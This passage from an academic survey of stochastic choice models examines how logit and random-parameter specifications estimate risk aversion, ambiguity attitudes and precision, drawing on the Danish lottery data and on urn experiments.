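Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same problem affects every ordered pair of lotteries in which neither dominates the other, for any independent and identically distributed shocks added to CRRA expected utility, not only logit's. The same is true under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), where u(m) = (1 − e^(−ωm))/ω. In the example, indifference under CARA is at ω = 0.02 and the turning point is at ω = 0.11. Replacing expected utility with prospect theory or another model that distorts probabilities does not generally help.

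Higher stakes make the problem worse. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the CRRA indifference point at 0.19 but lowers the turning point from 0.75 to about 0.42. The probability of choosing the gamble is 2.4% at that turning point and rises to 23.1% by ω = 1. With payoffs a hundred times larger, the turning point is about 0.34, and it approaches 0.19 as the stakes keep growing. With λ fixed, the estimate of ω for someone who almost never takes such a gamble can't be far above the indifference point, however risk-averse they are.

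The ratio form, which Holt and Laury used, does not solve the problem either. In the original example, the ratio of the gamble's expected utility to the utility of $5 is lowest when ω is about 0.57 and rises as ω increases further. Above ω = 1, CRRA utilities are negative and the formula no longer applies.

### What happened to the Danish estimates

In Andersen and colleagues' experiment, 253 participants made 7,928 choices across 40 pairs of lotteries, though many saw only some of the pairs. Neither lottery dominates the other in 36 of the pairs. For 22 of these 36, the turning point of the CRRA logit is below 0.66, the value of ω that Apesteguia and Ballester estimated when they fitted this model to the whole sample. Their random parameter model gave an estimate of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates runs from 0.07 to 0.13.

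The gap is wider among more cautious participants. For the 20% who chose the riskier lottery least often, the estimates are 1.46 and 1.87. The study's time-preference estimates show no such gap.

The logit estimate of λ changed even more, rising from 0.275 in the full sample to 129 in the most risk-averse fifth, while the precision of the random parameter model hardly changed. Much of the increase in λ compensates for the changing unit of utility. The gap between the utilities of 3,850 and 100 kroner is about 34 at the lower estimate of ω and 0.21 at the higher one. When Apesteguia and Ballester kept λ at its full-sample value, the logit estimate of ω for the most risk-averse fifth was only 0.71, compared with 1.92 in the random parameter model.

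Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the gaps as bias in the logit estimates. Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, reply that a lower estimate is not necessarily biased. In the logit model ω is a fixed trait, while in the random parameter model the reported figure is the average of a trait that varies from choice to choice. We also don't know which model, if either, is true.

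Conte and Hey tested whether each model can recover its own parameters by simulating 1,000 sets of answers to the Danish questions from each one. When the logit model generated the answers with ω set to 0.661, logit recovered 0.661 on average and the random parameter model gave 0.696. When the random parameter model generated them with an average ω of 0.752, it recovered 0.752, while logit gave 0.676. In both cases, the model that generated the answers also fitted them better.

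So non-monotonicity alone does not prevent logit from finding the right ω. But the simulations don't show that the logit estimate of 0.66 for the actual Danes is correct. The two estimates for the Danes differed by 0.09. In the simulations, the gap was 0.08 when the random parameter model was true and less than 0.04 when logit was true. This is some evidence that the random parameter model describes the Danish data better, although both models could be wrong in ways that produce the same gap.

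### Changing where the noise enters

Random parameter models avoid the problem because their noise shifts ω itself, so the unit of utility does not matter. But they give the better lottery a probability of 1 whenever everyone agrees on which one is better. In the last row of each Danish list, a single person taking the lower sum would give the whole data set a probability of zero under such a model. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore added a tremble, as they did for the time choices, and estimated it at 5.1%, compared with 3.4% in the logit model.

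The same certainty can arise between two risky lotteries. Replacing a prize with a fair gamble around it gives a mean-preserving spread, which every risk-averse person dislikes. If all the draws of ω are positive, the model predicts that nobody ever chooses the spread. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) set random parameter models aside in *Risk Aversion Reversals* because these models can't describe how often people with different levels of risk aversion choose the spread by mistake.

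Conte and Hey add the practical objection that choice probabilities can be hard to calculate when several parameters are random. With one random parameter, the analyst needs only the value of ω at which the two lotteries in each pair are equally good. Adding random parameters turns this switching point into a boundary in the parameter space, and the analyst must calculate the probability on either side of it. The extension to risk and time preferences together requires this calculation.

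Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility model keeps the additive noise but corrects the unit. It divides the difference in expected utility by the utility gap between the best and worst prizes in the two lotteries:

log-odds of x against y = λ × [EU(x) − EU(y)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

In the table above, this means dividing the second column by the third. The result falls from −0.08 at ω = 0.5 to −0.18 at 0.75, −0.71 at 2 and −0.90 at 5, so more risk-averse people always choose the gamble less often.

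Wilcox proved that the correction works for mean-preserving spreads when both lotteries use the same three prizes. It can fail with more prizes. Apesteguia and Ballester compare two lotteries over prizes of 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100. The safer one pays 50 with probability 0.9, and 0 or 100 with probability 0.05 each. The riskier one pays 10 or 90 with probability 0.4 each, and 0 or 100 with probability 0.1 each. A person with ω = 0.9 chooses the riskier lottery more often than a person with ω = 0.7.

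Keffert and Schweizer do not think this pair should count against the model, but they find another that should. One lottery pays 2, 3, 8 or 10 with equal probability, and the other pays 4 or 7. The failure of monotonicity is slight, since the rescaled difference in favour of the second lottery peaks at 0.267 when ω is about 5.6, then declines towards 0.25. Contextual utility therefore seems a real improvement for ordinary price lists, though it is not monotone in general. In larger menus it violates IIA, because adding a lottery with a more extreme prize changes the divisor for every comparison.

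### Does monotonicity ask too much?

Keffert and Schweizer agree that logit on expected utility is badly behaved, but argue that its critics demand monotone choice probabilities in cases where we shouldn't expect them.

One lottery pays $10 or $100 with equal probability. Another also pays $10 half the time, but otherwise pays $80 or $120 with equal probability. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between them. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is $10 in both, and so is nearly indifferent too. The preference for the first lottery must therefore be strongest at some intermediate level of risk aversion.

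Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference by the payment that, if added to every prize of the worse lottery, would make it as good as the better one. With CRRA utility, this payment is about 24 cents at ω = 0.5, 19 cents at ω = 1 and less than a cent at ω = 3. If people make more mistakes when they care less, the person with ω = 3 should choose the riskier lottery more often than the person with ω = 0.5. In a model that is monotone even for pairs like this one, choice probabilities cannot depend on how strong preferences are.

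They propose a weaker requirement, that choice probabilities be monotone only for pairs where the compensating payment rises with ω. This requirement covers every choice between a lottery and a sure sum. Under CRRA and CARA it also covers two-prize lotteries with matching probabilities, including those in the usual price lists. It covers the original example with the sure $5 too, and logit on expected utility fails the requirement there. Their argument therefore narrows the case against additive noise but does not justify the standard model.

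An obvious alternative is to apply logit to certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people consider as good as each lottery. The precision parameter is then measured per dollar for everyone. This works for a choice between a lottery and a sure sum, because the lottery's certainty equivalent falls as ω rises while the sure sum does not change. It also works for two risky lotteries under CARA, where the difference in certainty equivalents equals the compensating payment.

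Under CRRA utility, logit on certainty equivalents often fails to predict that more risk-averse people choose the safer lottery more often. One Danish question offered a choice between a lottery paying 4,500 or 50 kroner with equal probability and a safer one paying 2,500 or 1,000 kroner with equal probability. As the risk-aversion coefficient ω rises above 1.67, the difference in certainty equivalents shrinks, so the model predicts that people choose the safer lottery less often. Keffert and Schweizer found such a turning point in 36 of the 40 Danish pairs. They also prove that logit on certainty equivalents satisfies even their weaker requirement only if utility is CARA.

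They propose applying logit directly to the compensating payments. The value of each lottery is minus the payment that would make it as good as the best one in the menu. For pairs, this model meets the weaker requirement, and it is about as easy to estimate as ordinary logit. With three or more lotteries, however, the third-best can be chosen more often than the second-best if a smaller payment would make it as good as the best. The relative odds of two inferior lotteries can also depend on which lottery is best, so the model violates IIA outside the CARA case.

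I expect the choice between these models to matter less for price lists than for more complicated lotteries. Keffert and Schweizer found that their model and the random parameter model gave fairly similar estimates for the Danish data.

### Estimating precision together with risk aversion

Analysts rarely know λ in advance. If they estimate it along with ω, the examples above become less troubling. Conte and Hey (2018) consider a person who chooses the $5 in the original example and again when the chance of $60 rises to 0.3. The second choice implies an ω above 0.80. With λ fixed at 1.5, the logit estimate of ω is about 1.5, but only because the likelihood starts to fall there. If λ is estimated too, the best fit has both parameters growing without limit, and ω also grows without limit in the random parameter model, because two cautious choices aren't enough to determine how cautious someone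 is.

If the person takes the gamble in the second question instead, ω must lie between 0.19 and 0.80, and both models' estimates fall in that range. A price list works by combining many such bounds.

*REDRUM* (Conte and Hey, 2026) generalizes the argument about λ. Multiplying every prize by k multiplies all differences in CRRA expected utility by k^(1−ω), and dividing λ by the same factor restores the original choice probabilities. For ω = 0.5 and prizes ten times as large, λ must fall from 1 to 0.32. An analyst who estimates ω and λ from the same choices will therefore get the same ω whether the prizes are in dollars or cents.

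This no longer works if some tasks have small prizes and others large ones. The model then has to use the same λ for both, and Conte and Hey find that this can distort the estimates of ω. Suppose a person's choice frequencies stay the same when every prize is multiplied by ten. Unless they are all 50%, the logit model can match them only if 10^(1−ω) = 1, which means ω = 1, whatever the person's actual attitude to risk. For the same reason, the discounted logit can match weakly stationary choices only with no discounting.

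Dagsvik proves that if multiplying all prizes by a common factor never changes the choice probabilities, a model based on expected utility must use either differences with logarithmic utility or ratios with a power function. Conte and Hey restored stable estimates in their simulations by letting the error scale differ between groups of tasks.

The Danish data support the claim that λ compensates for much of the problem. Keffert and Schweizer estimated ω separately for each of the 253 participants. The logit estimates were compressed into a narrow range when all participants shared one λ, but when each participant had their own, the estimates mostly agreed with those from the random parameter model and the model based on compensating payments.

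### Predictions at other stakes

Sung and Wincelberg show that the problem returns when an analyst uses the fitted models for prediction. Their example has two people, Anne and Bob, with CRRA utility and normally distributed noise. Anne is more risk-averse than Bob (ω of 0.8 versus 0.3), and her choices are less noisy (variance of 0.5 versus 1). Each choice is between a sure sum and a 50-50 gamble with the same average payoff. The table gives the probability of choosing the sure sum, first with the payoffs shown and then with all payoffs tripled.

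| Sure sum against gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 against $4 or $12 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| $10 against $4 or $16 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| $14 against $6 or $22 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Anne chooses the sure sum more often than Bob at the original stakes, but less often when the stakes triple. Sung and Wincelberg call it a reversal when the more risk-averse person chooses the safer option less often.

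The cause is again the factor k^(1−ω). Tripling the payoffs multiplies Anne's utility differences by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16. In the three rows, Bob overtakes Anne once the payoffs are 1.96, 1.65 and 1.16 times the originals. Making Anne's choices more precise would raise these multiples but would not stop Bob from overtaking her, because the ratio of his utility differences to hers grows without limit as the stakes rise.

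Giving Anne and Bob different noise distributions doesn't remove the reversals either. Sung and Wincelberg then let the amount of noise depend on the menu, requiring only that it vary continuously, so that similar menus have similar noise. They prove that two utility functions produce reversals under every such specification exactly when the ratio of their second derivatives, u″(Bob)/u″(Anne), is unbounded.

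The second derivative matters because a small fair gamble around a payoff m reduces expected utility roughly in proportion to −u″(m). For CRRA, the ratio of Bob's −u″(m) to Anne's is (0.3/0.8) × m^0.5, which has no upper limit. Suppose two lotteries almost always pay $10 and differ only in how they spread a rare, very large prize. By continuity, each person's noise must be close to its level for a choice between $10 and $10. But if the prize is large enough, Bob's utility difference can exceed Anne's by any factor. Using certainty equivalents doesn't help, because it amounts to another continuous change in the noise.

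The theorem guarantees that reversals exist, but they can be tiny, because both people choose almost at random when the prize is rare enough. Keffert and Schweizer also doubt that choices should be monotone for pairs of this kind. The Anne and Bob table is more worrying for applied work, since its reversals reach nine percentage points with payoffs under $70.

### Where the two sides disagree

Conte and Hey's mathematics is compatible with Sung and Wincelberg's, since both follow from how CRRA utility differences change with the stakes. Conte and Hey examine whether an analyst can estimate ω from a given set of tasks, while Sung and Wincelberg examine whether the estimated model makes sensible predictions about who will take more risks in other tasks.

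Suppose an analyst sees only the tripled choices. Bob takes the sure sum more often than Anne in every row, yet with enough data the analyst will estimate her ω at 0.8 and his at 0.3. Conte and Hey consider this a success because the method has recovered the true parameters. Sung and Wincelberg object that the method ranks Anne as more risk-averse even though Bob behaves more cautiously in all the data.

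Separate error scales can fit both the original and the tripled choices, even if real people like Anne remain the more cautious at both levels. But they do not determine which scale to use at untested stakes. A rule that lowers λ as the payoffs grow could supply that scale and remove the reversals in the table. If the rule is continuous, though, the theorem implies that reversals remain in some other choices.

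Conte and Hey's defence therefore justifies estimating ω from one price list with a freely estimated λ, but it does not justify using the fitted parameters to predict which of two people will buy more insurance, where the sums may be a thousand times larger.

Some evidence suggests that the reversals are unrealistic. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by David Bruner, in which more risk-averse people were less likely to choose the riskier of two lotteries with the same average payoff. That fits the ordinary idea of risk aversion, but one experiment can't show what happens over a wide range of stakes.

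### Utility functions that avoid forced reversals

Sung and Wincelberg solve this by replacing CRRA. One option is a weighted average of two fixed utility functions, where people differ only in the weight they give to the more risk-averse one. For example, u(m) = w × ln(m) + (1 − w) × m, where a higher w means more risk aversion. When someone chooses between a gamble and its average payoff for certain, the linear part cancels. If Anne has w = 0.8 and Bob has w = 0.3, his utility difference between the two options is three eighths of hers at any stakes, so with the same λ she is always more likely to choose the sure amount.

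The mixture is also monotone in Apesteguia and Ballester's example, because the gamble's expected utility minus the utility of $5 is 1.9 − 3.1w, which falls as w rises. In a logit model of mean and variance, the aversion parameter also enters the value of a lottery linearly, so that model is monotone too.

Another option is u(m) = ln(α + m), where people differ in α and a lower α means more risk aversion. Reversals can still occur with either family. If Anne's choices are much noisier than Bob's, she may still choose the riskier lottery more often, but because of her noise rather than the utility function.

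The mixture requires the analyst to fix the two component functions in advance, and the less risk-averse component dominates as payoffs grow. With the logarithmic and linear mixture, Anne's relative risk aversion falls from 0.29 at $10 to 0.004 at $1,000, so the model implies that even she is practically risk-neutral over sums that most people would hesitate to gamble.

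## Logit models of choice under ambiguity

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, which are not given for an ambiguous bet. People could instead use their best guesses, which economists call subjective probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that people whose choices satisfy certain axioms act as if they had such probabilities. The logit formula could then use subjective expected utility as it does expected utility for lotteries. A hypothetical experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why many researchers use alternatives to subjective expected utility.

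### The Ellsberg pattern

Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and Urn II contains 50 of each. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if correct. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer Urn II whether they bet on red or black. Experiments with real money have confirmed this, as Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008) note in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*.

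No single belief about Urn I can produce both preferences. If p is the subjective probability of red in Urn I, strictly preferring Urn II for red requires p < 0.5, while strictly preferring it for black requires 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5. Someone with p = 0.5 might pick Urn II both times, but only because they are indifferent.

Logit noise doesn't remove the contradiction. If U is the utility of winning minus the utility of losing, the log-odds of choosing Urn II are λU(0.5 − p) for red and λU(p − 0.5) for black, which add up to zero. A person who chooses Urn II 60% of the time for red must therefore choose it 40% of the time for black. If the two choices are independent, this person has a 24% chance of picking Urn II both times and a 24% chance of picking Urn I both times. As long as each person holds a single belief, the two patterns are equally common and neither can exceed 25%,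 even if beliefs differ from person to person. An experiment therefore counts against this model only if the people who choose the known urn twice clearly outnumber those who choose the unknown urn twice.

### Valuing an ambiguous bet

Suppose an urn contains 25 red balls, 25 black balls and 50 more that are red or black in an unknown mix. A bet on red pays $20, and the alternative is a sure $8. Let utility equal dollars and λ be 0.5 per dollar. Someone whose subjective probability of red is 0.5 values the bet at $10, so the log-odds of choosing it are 1 and the probability of choosing it is 73.1%.

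Neuroscientists often use a formula in which ambiguity lowers the effective probability of winning:

value = (p − β × A/2) × m^(1−ω),

where m is the prize, A is the fraction of the urn whose colours are hidden, p is the midpoint of the possible probabilities and β is ambiguity aversion. The formula is associated with Levy and colleagues (2010), who in *Neural representation of subjective value under risk and ambiguity* scanned people's brains while they chose between such options. Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex reflected the value of both risky and ambiguous options. With β = 0.65, the effective probability in the urn example is 0.5 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.3375, which makes the bet worth $6.75.

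Maxmin expected utility, as before, takes the worst case in the set K of possible probabilities:

value = minimum of EU(p) over all p in K.

If K includes every mix the urn could contain, the lowest probability of red is 0.25 and the bet is worth $5. Alpha-maxmin expected utility also gives some weight to the best case:

value = α × lowest EU + (1 − α) × highest EU.

With α = 0.75, the bet is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = $7.50.

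For bets that pay one prize or nothing, the Levy formula is alpha-maxmin in another notation. Alpha-maxmin puts weight α on the lowest probability, p − A/2, and 1 − α on the highest, p + A/2. The weighted average is p − (2α − 1) × A/2, so β equals 2α − 1. A β of 1 is maxmin, and a β of 0.65 corresponds to an α of 0.825. Values of β below −1 or above 1 have no such interpretation, but researchers sometimes allow them. *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value* (2025) set the bounds at −5 and 5. At β = 5, the effective probability of winning the urn bet would be −0.75.

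The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, assumes that people can also judge how likely each possible mix is. They calculate the expected utility under each mix, apply a function φ to it, and average the results:

value = Σ μ(p) × φ(EU(p)),

where μ(p) is the probability that p is the right one. A concave φ gives bad mixes more influence, which produces ambiguity aversion. Conte and Hey (2012), in *Assessing Multiple Prior Models of Behaviour under Ambiguity*, use φ(x) = (1 − e^(−sx))/(1 − e^(−s)), with utility scaled so that the prize is 1 and nothing is 0. As s approaches zero, the model becomes expected utility. Suppose the person thinks that 25, 50 and 75 red balls are equally likely and has s = 4. The bet is then as good as a known 42.3% chance of $20, or a sure $8.46.

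Applying the logit rule to these dollar values gives the following probabilities.

| Valuation | Value of the bet | Probability of choosing it over $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single belief of 0.5 | $10.00 | 73.1% |
| Levy formula, β = 0.65 | $6.75 | 34.9% |
| Maxmin | $5.00 | 18.2% |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | $7.50 | 43.8% |
| Smooth model, s = 4 | $8.46 | 55.7% |

Most of the differences in the table come from the parameter values. With a suitable β, the Levy formula would also value the bet at $8.46, so a single bet can't show which model is right. Changing the amount of ambiguity is more informative. Halving the hidden part of the urn halves the reduction in the effective probability under the Levy formula, from 16.3 to 8.1 percentage points, but cuts it to about a quarter in the smooth example, from 7.7 to 2.0 points.

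The models also need different inputs. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out that alpha-maxmin works directly from the set of possible distributions, while the smooth model also needs a prior over them. In most experiments participants are not given that prior, so the analyst must assume or estimate it.

### More ambiguity aversion and more ambiguous choices

The smooth model can have the same problem as logit on CRRA expected utility. The table converts the bet's value into dollars before applying the logit rule. Conte and Hey instead add the error directly to the average of φ, whose scale changes with s. The probabilities below use the same precision, 10 per unit of scaled utility.

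| s | Logit on dollar values | Logit on average φ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 38.1% | 47.1% |
| 20 | 27.8% | 49.5% |

When s is high, φ is nearly flat except close to zero, so both options have values near 1 and the error largely determines the choice. A more ambiguity-averse person can then choose the ambiguous bet more often than a less averse person. A separate error size for each person would compensate for much of this within one set of tasks, as it does for risk. Conte and Hey estimated their models this way, but they also estimated them on pooled data, with the same error size for everyone who follows the smooth model.

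The Levy formula avoids the problem for ambiguity aversion because β enters it linearly, so the log-odds of choosing an ambiguous bet over a sure sum always fall as β rises. Its risk parameter, ω, still has the turning point found in logit models based on expected utility. For example, the task in *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes* (2025) includes a choice between a 25% chance of $25 and a sure $5. As ω rises, the value of the gamble minus that of the $5 falls to −1 at ω = 0.57, then rises to −0.75 at ω = 1.

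### Separating ambiguity aversion from noise

Suppose a person chooses the $20 urn bet over the sure $8 half the time. If β is 0.4, the bet is worth $8 to them, and the probability of choosing it is 50% whatever the precision λ. If λ is close to zero, the probability is about 50% whatever their attitude to ambiguity. The choice rate therefore can't distinguish someone whose ambiguity aversion exactly offsets the bet's better average payoff from someone who is barely paying attention.

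Raising the prize from $20 to $30 distinguishes an ambiguity-averse person from a noisy one. The ambiguity-averse person, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, values the larger bet at $12, and the probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 88.1%. For the noisy person, with λ = 0.02 and no ambiguity aversion, the probability rises only from 51.0% to 53.5%. Making the odds known also distinguishes them. If the urn were known to contain exactly 50 red balls, the ambiguity-averse person would choose the $20 bet 73.1% of the time, while the noisy person would still choose it 51.0% of the time.

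Comparing how often people choose known and unknown odds isn't enough to measure ambiguity aversion. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* calls the difference in average choices a relatively crude measure. In the example, hiding half the urn lowers the precise person's choice rate by 23 percentage points. It lowers the rate by only 2.5 points for someone with λ = 0.02 and β = 1, even though this person is more ambiguity-averse.

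A good design therefore varies the prize, the known probability and the amount of ambiguity separately. The 2025 task with qualitative outcomes does this in its monetary part, with prizes from $5 to $25, three known probabilities and three levels of ambiguity. The fits for some participants can still fail. *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?* tried 27 sets of starting values for each participant but excluded four people whose estimates did not converge.

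Most of these fits also assume that people are equally precise about known and unknown odds. If ambiguous bets are harder to evaluate, the additional noise pulls choice rates towards 50%. People then choose an attractive ambiguous bet less often for a reason unrelated to ambiguity aversion, but in a model with only one λ, part of that drop will show up in the estimate of β. An analyst can check this by estimating λ from the ambiguous bets alone, if their prizes vary enough.

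Another design avoids having to measure the utility of money. Participants choose between a prize if some event happens and the same prize with a known probability. The matching probability is the known probability at which they are indifferent. For someone neutral towards ambiguity, the matching probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to one, whatever that person believes about the event. If both are 0.45, ambiguity aversion lowers them by an average of five percentage points. Noise appears as inconsistent answers, such as a higher matching probability for "the index rises by more than 10%" than for "the index rises".

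Researchers usually pay participants for one question chosen at random, which can undermine any of these designs. If someone bets on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black in another, and each question is equally likely to count, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. An ambiguity-averse person who notices this may look neutral. *Randomize at your own Risk* warns that this makes ambiguity attitudes hard to observe. The same kind of hedging makes ambiguity aversion conflict with treating decisions separately.

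### Experiments with explicit error models

Participants may also suspect the experimenter of rigging Ellsberg's urn. To avoid this, Hey and colleagues used a bingo blower, a glass-sided box in which a jet of air keeps pink, blue and yellow balls moving. Participants could see the balls but could not count them when the blower held 40. They could count ten, so the ten-ball treatment involved only risk. The 48 participants each made 162 choices between bets on which they could lose £10, win £10 or win £100.

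The team fitted 12 models to each person's choices. Models that assign a value to each bet added a normally distributed error to the difference in value, as in probit. Simple rules, such as choosing the bet with the best worst outcome, had a tremble instead. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, the best models overall were decision field theory and a version of prospect theory in which the weights on the colours need not add up to one. The simple rules did almost as well as expected utility.

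Decision field theory values bets as expected utility does and differs only in its error. The error is larger when the payoffs of the two bets differ more from colour to colour, and it disappears when both options are certain. The model therefore predicts that people never choose a certain $10 over a certain $20, whereas logit predicts that they sometimes do. Changing only the error improved on expected utility, which suggests that some apparent failures of expected utility are really failures of the error model.

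These rankings are fragile, however. When Hey and colleagues held back 20 of each person's choices, the model that fit best also predicted best for only half of the participants. Their later analysis (2010) emphasised prediction more and favoured maxmin, alpha-maxmin and a maxmax model that uses the highest expected utility.

Conte and Hey found that a different model performed best with a different kind of ambiguity. Their 149 participants made 256 choices between sets of urns. The computer picked an urn from the chosen set, with equal probability for each, and then drew a ball from that urn. Participants chose their own winning colour, which removed any reason for suspicion. The only possible prize was €40, so the analysis did not need a curved utility function. The error model combined normally distributed noise with a tremble.

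When Conte and Hey fitted the models to each person separately, 56% of participants followed the smooth model, 24% expected utility, 11% rank-dependent utility (which transforms the probabilities) and 9% alpha-maxmin. Based on the pooled model's predictions for choices not used to estimate it, 53% were in the smooth group and only 3% in the alpha-maxmin group. But about 27% of participants changed group depending on whether Conte and Hey classified them by the choices used for estimation or by the remaining choices.

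The smooth model's success is less surprising given that the participants knew the probability of each urn. The smooth model uses those probabilities, whereas alpha-maxmin uses only the best and worst urns. Conte and Hey themselves have doubts about whether probabilities of probabilities are the right way to represent ambiguity. Their results are probably better evidence of how people handle two-stage lotteries than of how they handle an urn like Ellsberg's.

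Stahl (2014), in *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences*, argues against fitting one set of average preferences to everyone. He found that the vast majority of his participants were not significantly ambiguity-averse and that a significant proportion were consistent with expected utility. However, a participant who shows no significant aversion may not be ambiguity-neutral, since their choices may be too noisy to reveal either.

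*The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025), a Dutch study, separates these possibilities better. It collected six waves of matching probabilities from 2,177 people, mostly for events such as a €1,000 investment in the Amsterdam stock index being worth more than €1,100 after six months. To discourage hedging, a random draw selected the paid question before participants made any choices. The model adds normal noise to each matching probability and estimates ambiguity aversion, error size and insensitivity, meaning how weakly people respond to changes in their own beliefs.

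The 2022 version, *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, reports median estimates of 0.028 for aversion, 0.60 for insensitivity and 0.076 for the standard deviation of the error. A person with these values would treat a bet on an event they consider 50% likely like a lottery with a 47% chance of winning, a 20% event like a 35% lottery, and an 80% event like a 59% lottery. They would seek ambiguity when winning is unlikely and avoid it when winning is likely. They would choose the 50% event over a 50% lottery about 36% of the time.

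Von Gaudecker and colleagues divide people into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One group is nearly neutral towards ambiguity, one is averse to it, one slightly seeks it and one chooses erratically. The erratic group is the oldest and has the lowest average education and numeracy. Its members' choices reveal little about their attitudes to ambiguity, but a model without an error term would still have assigned them such attitudes.

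Not all recent estimates show ambiguity aversion on average. In *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty* (2025), participants were willing to pay slightly more for lotteries with more unknown information. Measured attitudes may differ between stated prices and choices, so this doesn't directly contradict the Dutch results. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides 4,486 decisions from laboratory and online urn tasks, on which researchers could compare several error models.

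### Random sets of beliefs

Lu (2021), in *Random ambiguity*, uses a random parameter model instead of adding noise. Each person follows maxmin expected utility with a fixed utility function, but the set of beliefs K is random. K may vary between people, or between one person's choices as information and attitudes change.

In the urn example, the bet is worth more than the sure $8 when the lowest probability of red in K is above 0.4. If this lowest probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5, people choose the bet 40% of the time. One of Lu's special cases mixes a fixed belief with a fixed set of beliefs, and only the weight on the set is random. For this bet, this case gives the Levy formula with a random β between 0 and 1 and no logit error. Larger belief sets never make the ambiguous bet more attractive relative to a sure sum.

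Lu proves that choices between two options are enough to recover the whole distribution of K, along with the utility function up to its unit and zero point. One option must be a sure payoff, and the other must sometimes be a lottery over bets. To see why bets on a single colour are not enough, consider two populations:

- In population A, half the people are certain that the probability of red is 0.5, and the other half consider anything from 0.3 to 0.7 possible.
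- In population B, half consider 0.3 to 0.5 possible, and the other half 0.5 to 0.7.

In both populations, the lowest probability of red is 0.3 for half the people and 0.5 for the rest, and the same is true of black. A $20 bet on either colour is therefore worth $6 to half of each population and $10 to the other half, so the two populations show the same pattern of choices between such bets and sure sums.

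Suppose a fair coin decides, before anyone draws a ball, whether a person bets on red or black. In Lu's model, people value this lottery at the average of what the two bets are worth to them separately. This average is $10 or $6 in population A and $8 for everyone in population B. Half of population A would prefer a sure $7 to the lottery, but nobody in population B would. An analyst can recover the joint distribution of the lowest and highest probabilities by varying the coin's bias and the sure sum.

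This method depends on people not treating the coin as a hedge. If people noticed that the coin guarantees a 50% chance of winning, they would value the lottery at $10 whatever their beliefs, and we could no longer use their choices to distinguish the two populations. Lu shows that one can also recover the distribution without such lotteries, but only with choices from larger menus.

Even with ideal data, a large belief set may mean that a person dislikes ambiguity or that they perceive a lot of it, and separating the two requires further restrictions. How often people choose the safe option also depends on their information. Suppose half of one group is certain that the ball is red and the other half that it is black. In a second group, half are certain that the odds are even and half consider every probability possible. Everyone chooses between a sure $12 and a $20 bet on red. Half of the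 first group and all of the second take the $12. The second group is therefore more averse to uncertainty in Lu's sense, although half of its members have a single belief and perceive no ambiguity.

Like the random parameter models for time and risk, Lu's model would need a tremble to fit data with plain mistakes. Inconsistent answers were common in the Dutch data, where 55% of participants in each wave gave a higher matching probability to some event than to a broader event that included it. Random belief sets can explain such answers if people draw a new set for each question, but not if each person keeps the same set throughout.

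## Using one precision parameter for time, risk and ambiguity

Suppose three researchers study the same person. One fits the discounted logit to choices between delayed rewards, another fits logit on expected utility to choices between lotteries, and the third fits logit on maxmin expected utility to bets on an urn. Each estimates a utility function and a λ. The three models share no parameters, but some options can be described in all of them. For example, a certain $20 today is a reward with no delay, a lottery with one prize, and an act that pays the same in every state of the world.

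### Options that belong to all three domains

A choice between $20 and $10, both certain and both paid today, is the same menu in all three models. A stochastic choice rule gives each menu one set of probabilities, so the models have to agree about it. With subscripts T, R and A for time, risk and ambiguity, the log-odds of a sure, immediate m against a sure, immediate n must satisfy

λ_T[u_T(m) − u_T(n)] = λ_R[u_R(m) − u_R(n)] = λ_A[u_A(m) − u_A(n)].

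With n fixed and m varying, this implies that λ_T × u_T, λ_R × u_R and λ_A × u_A can differ only by a constant. The three values of λ can still differ if the researchers measure utility in different units. But if the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of $10 is 1 in all three models, then λ and the whole utility function must be the same in all three.

This requirement is easy to violate. Suppose the time researcher uses linear utility and finds λ = 0.2 per dollar, while the risk researcher uses u(m) = 2√m, the CRRA function with ω = 0.5, and finds λ = 1. For a choice between $20 and $10, the time model gives an 88.1% probability of choosing the larger amount and the risk model gives 93.2%. For $110 against $100, the time model still gives 88.1%, but the risk model gives 72.6%. Changing either λ can't reconcile the two models, because one utility function is linear and the other is curved.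 Researchers who assume linear utility for delayed rewards and curved utility for lotteries are using models that make different predictions about choices between sure, immediate amounts. They could keep linear utility in both domains if something else explained the person's caution towards lotteries, such as underweighting the probability of winning, which wouldn't affect choices between sure amounts.

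Comparing the λ of 1 for risk with the λ of 0.2 for time also doesn't show whether this person is more precise about risk. The comparison needs a common unit, such as the change in log-odds per extra dollar, which is λ times the slope of the utility function. In the risk model, this is 0.32 at $10 and 0.10 at $100, while in the time model it is 0.2 at every amount. The risk model is therefore more precise than the time model below $25 and less precise above it.

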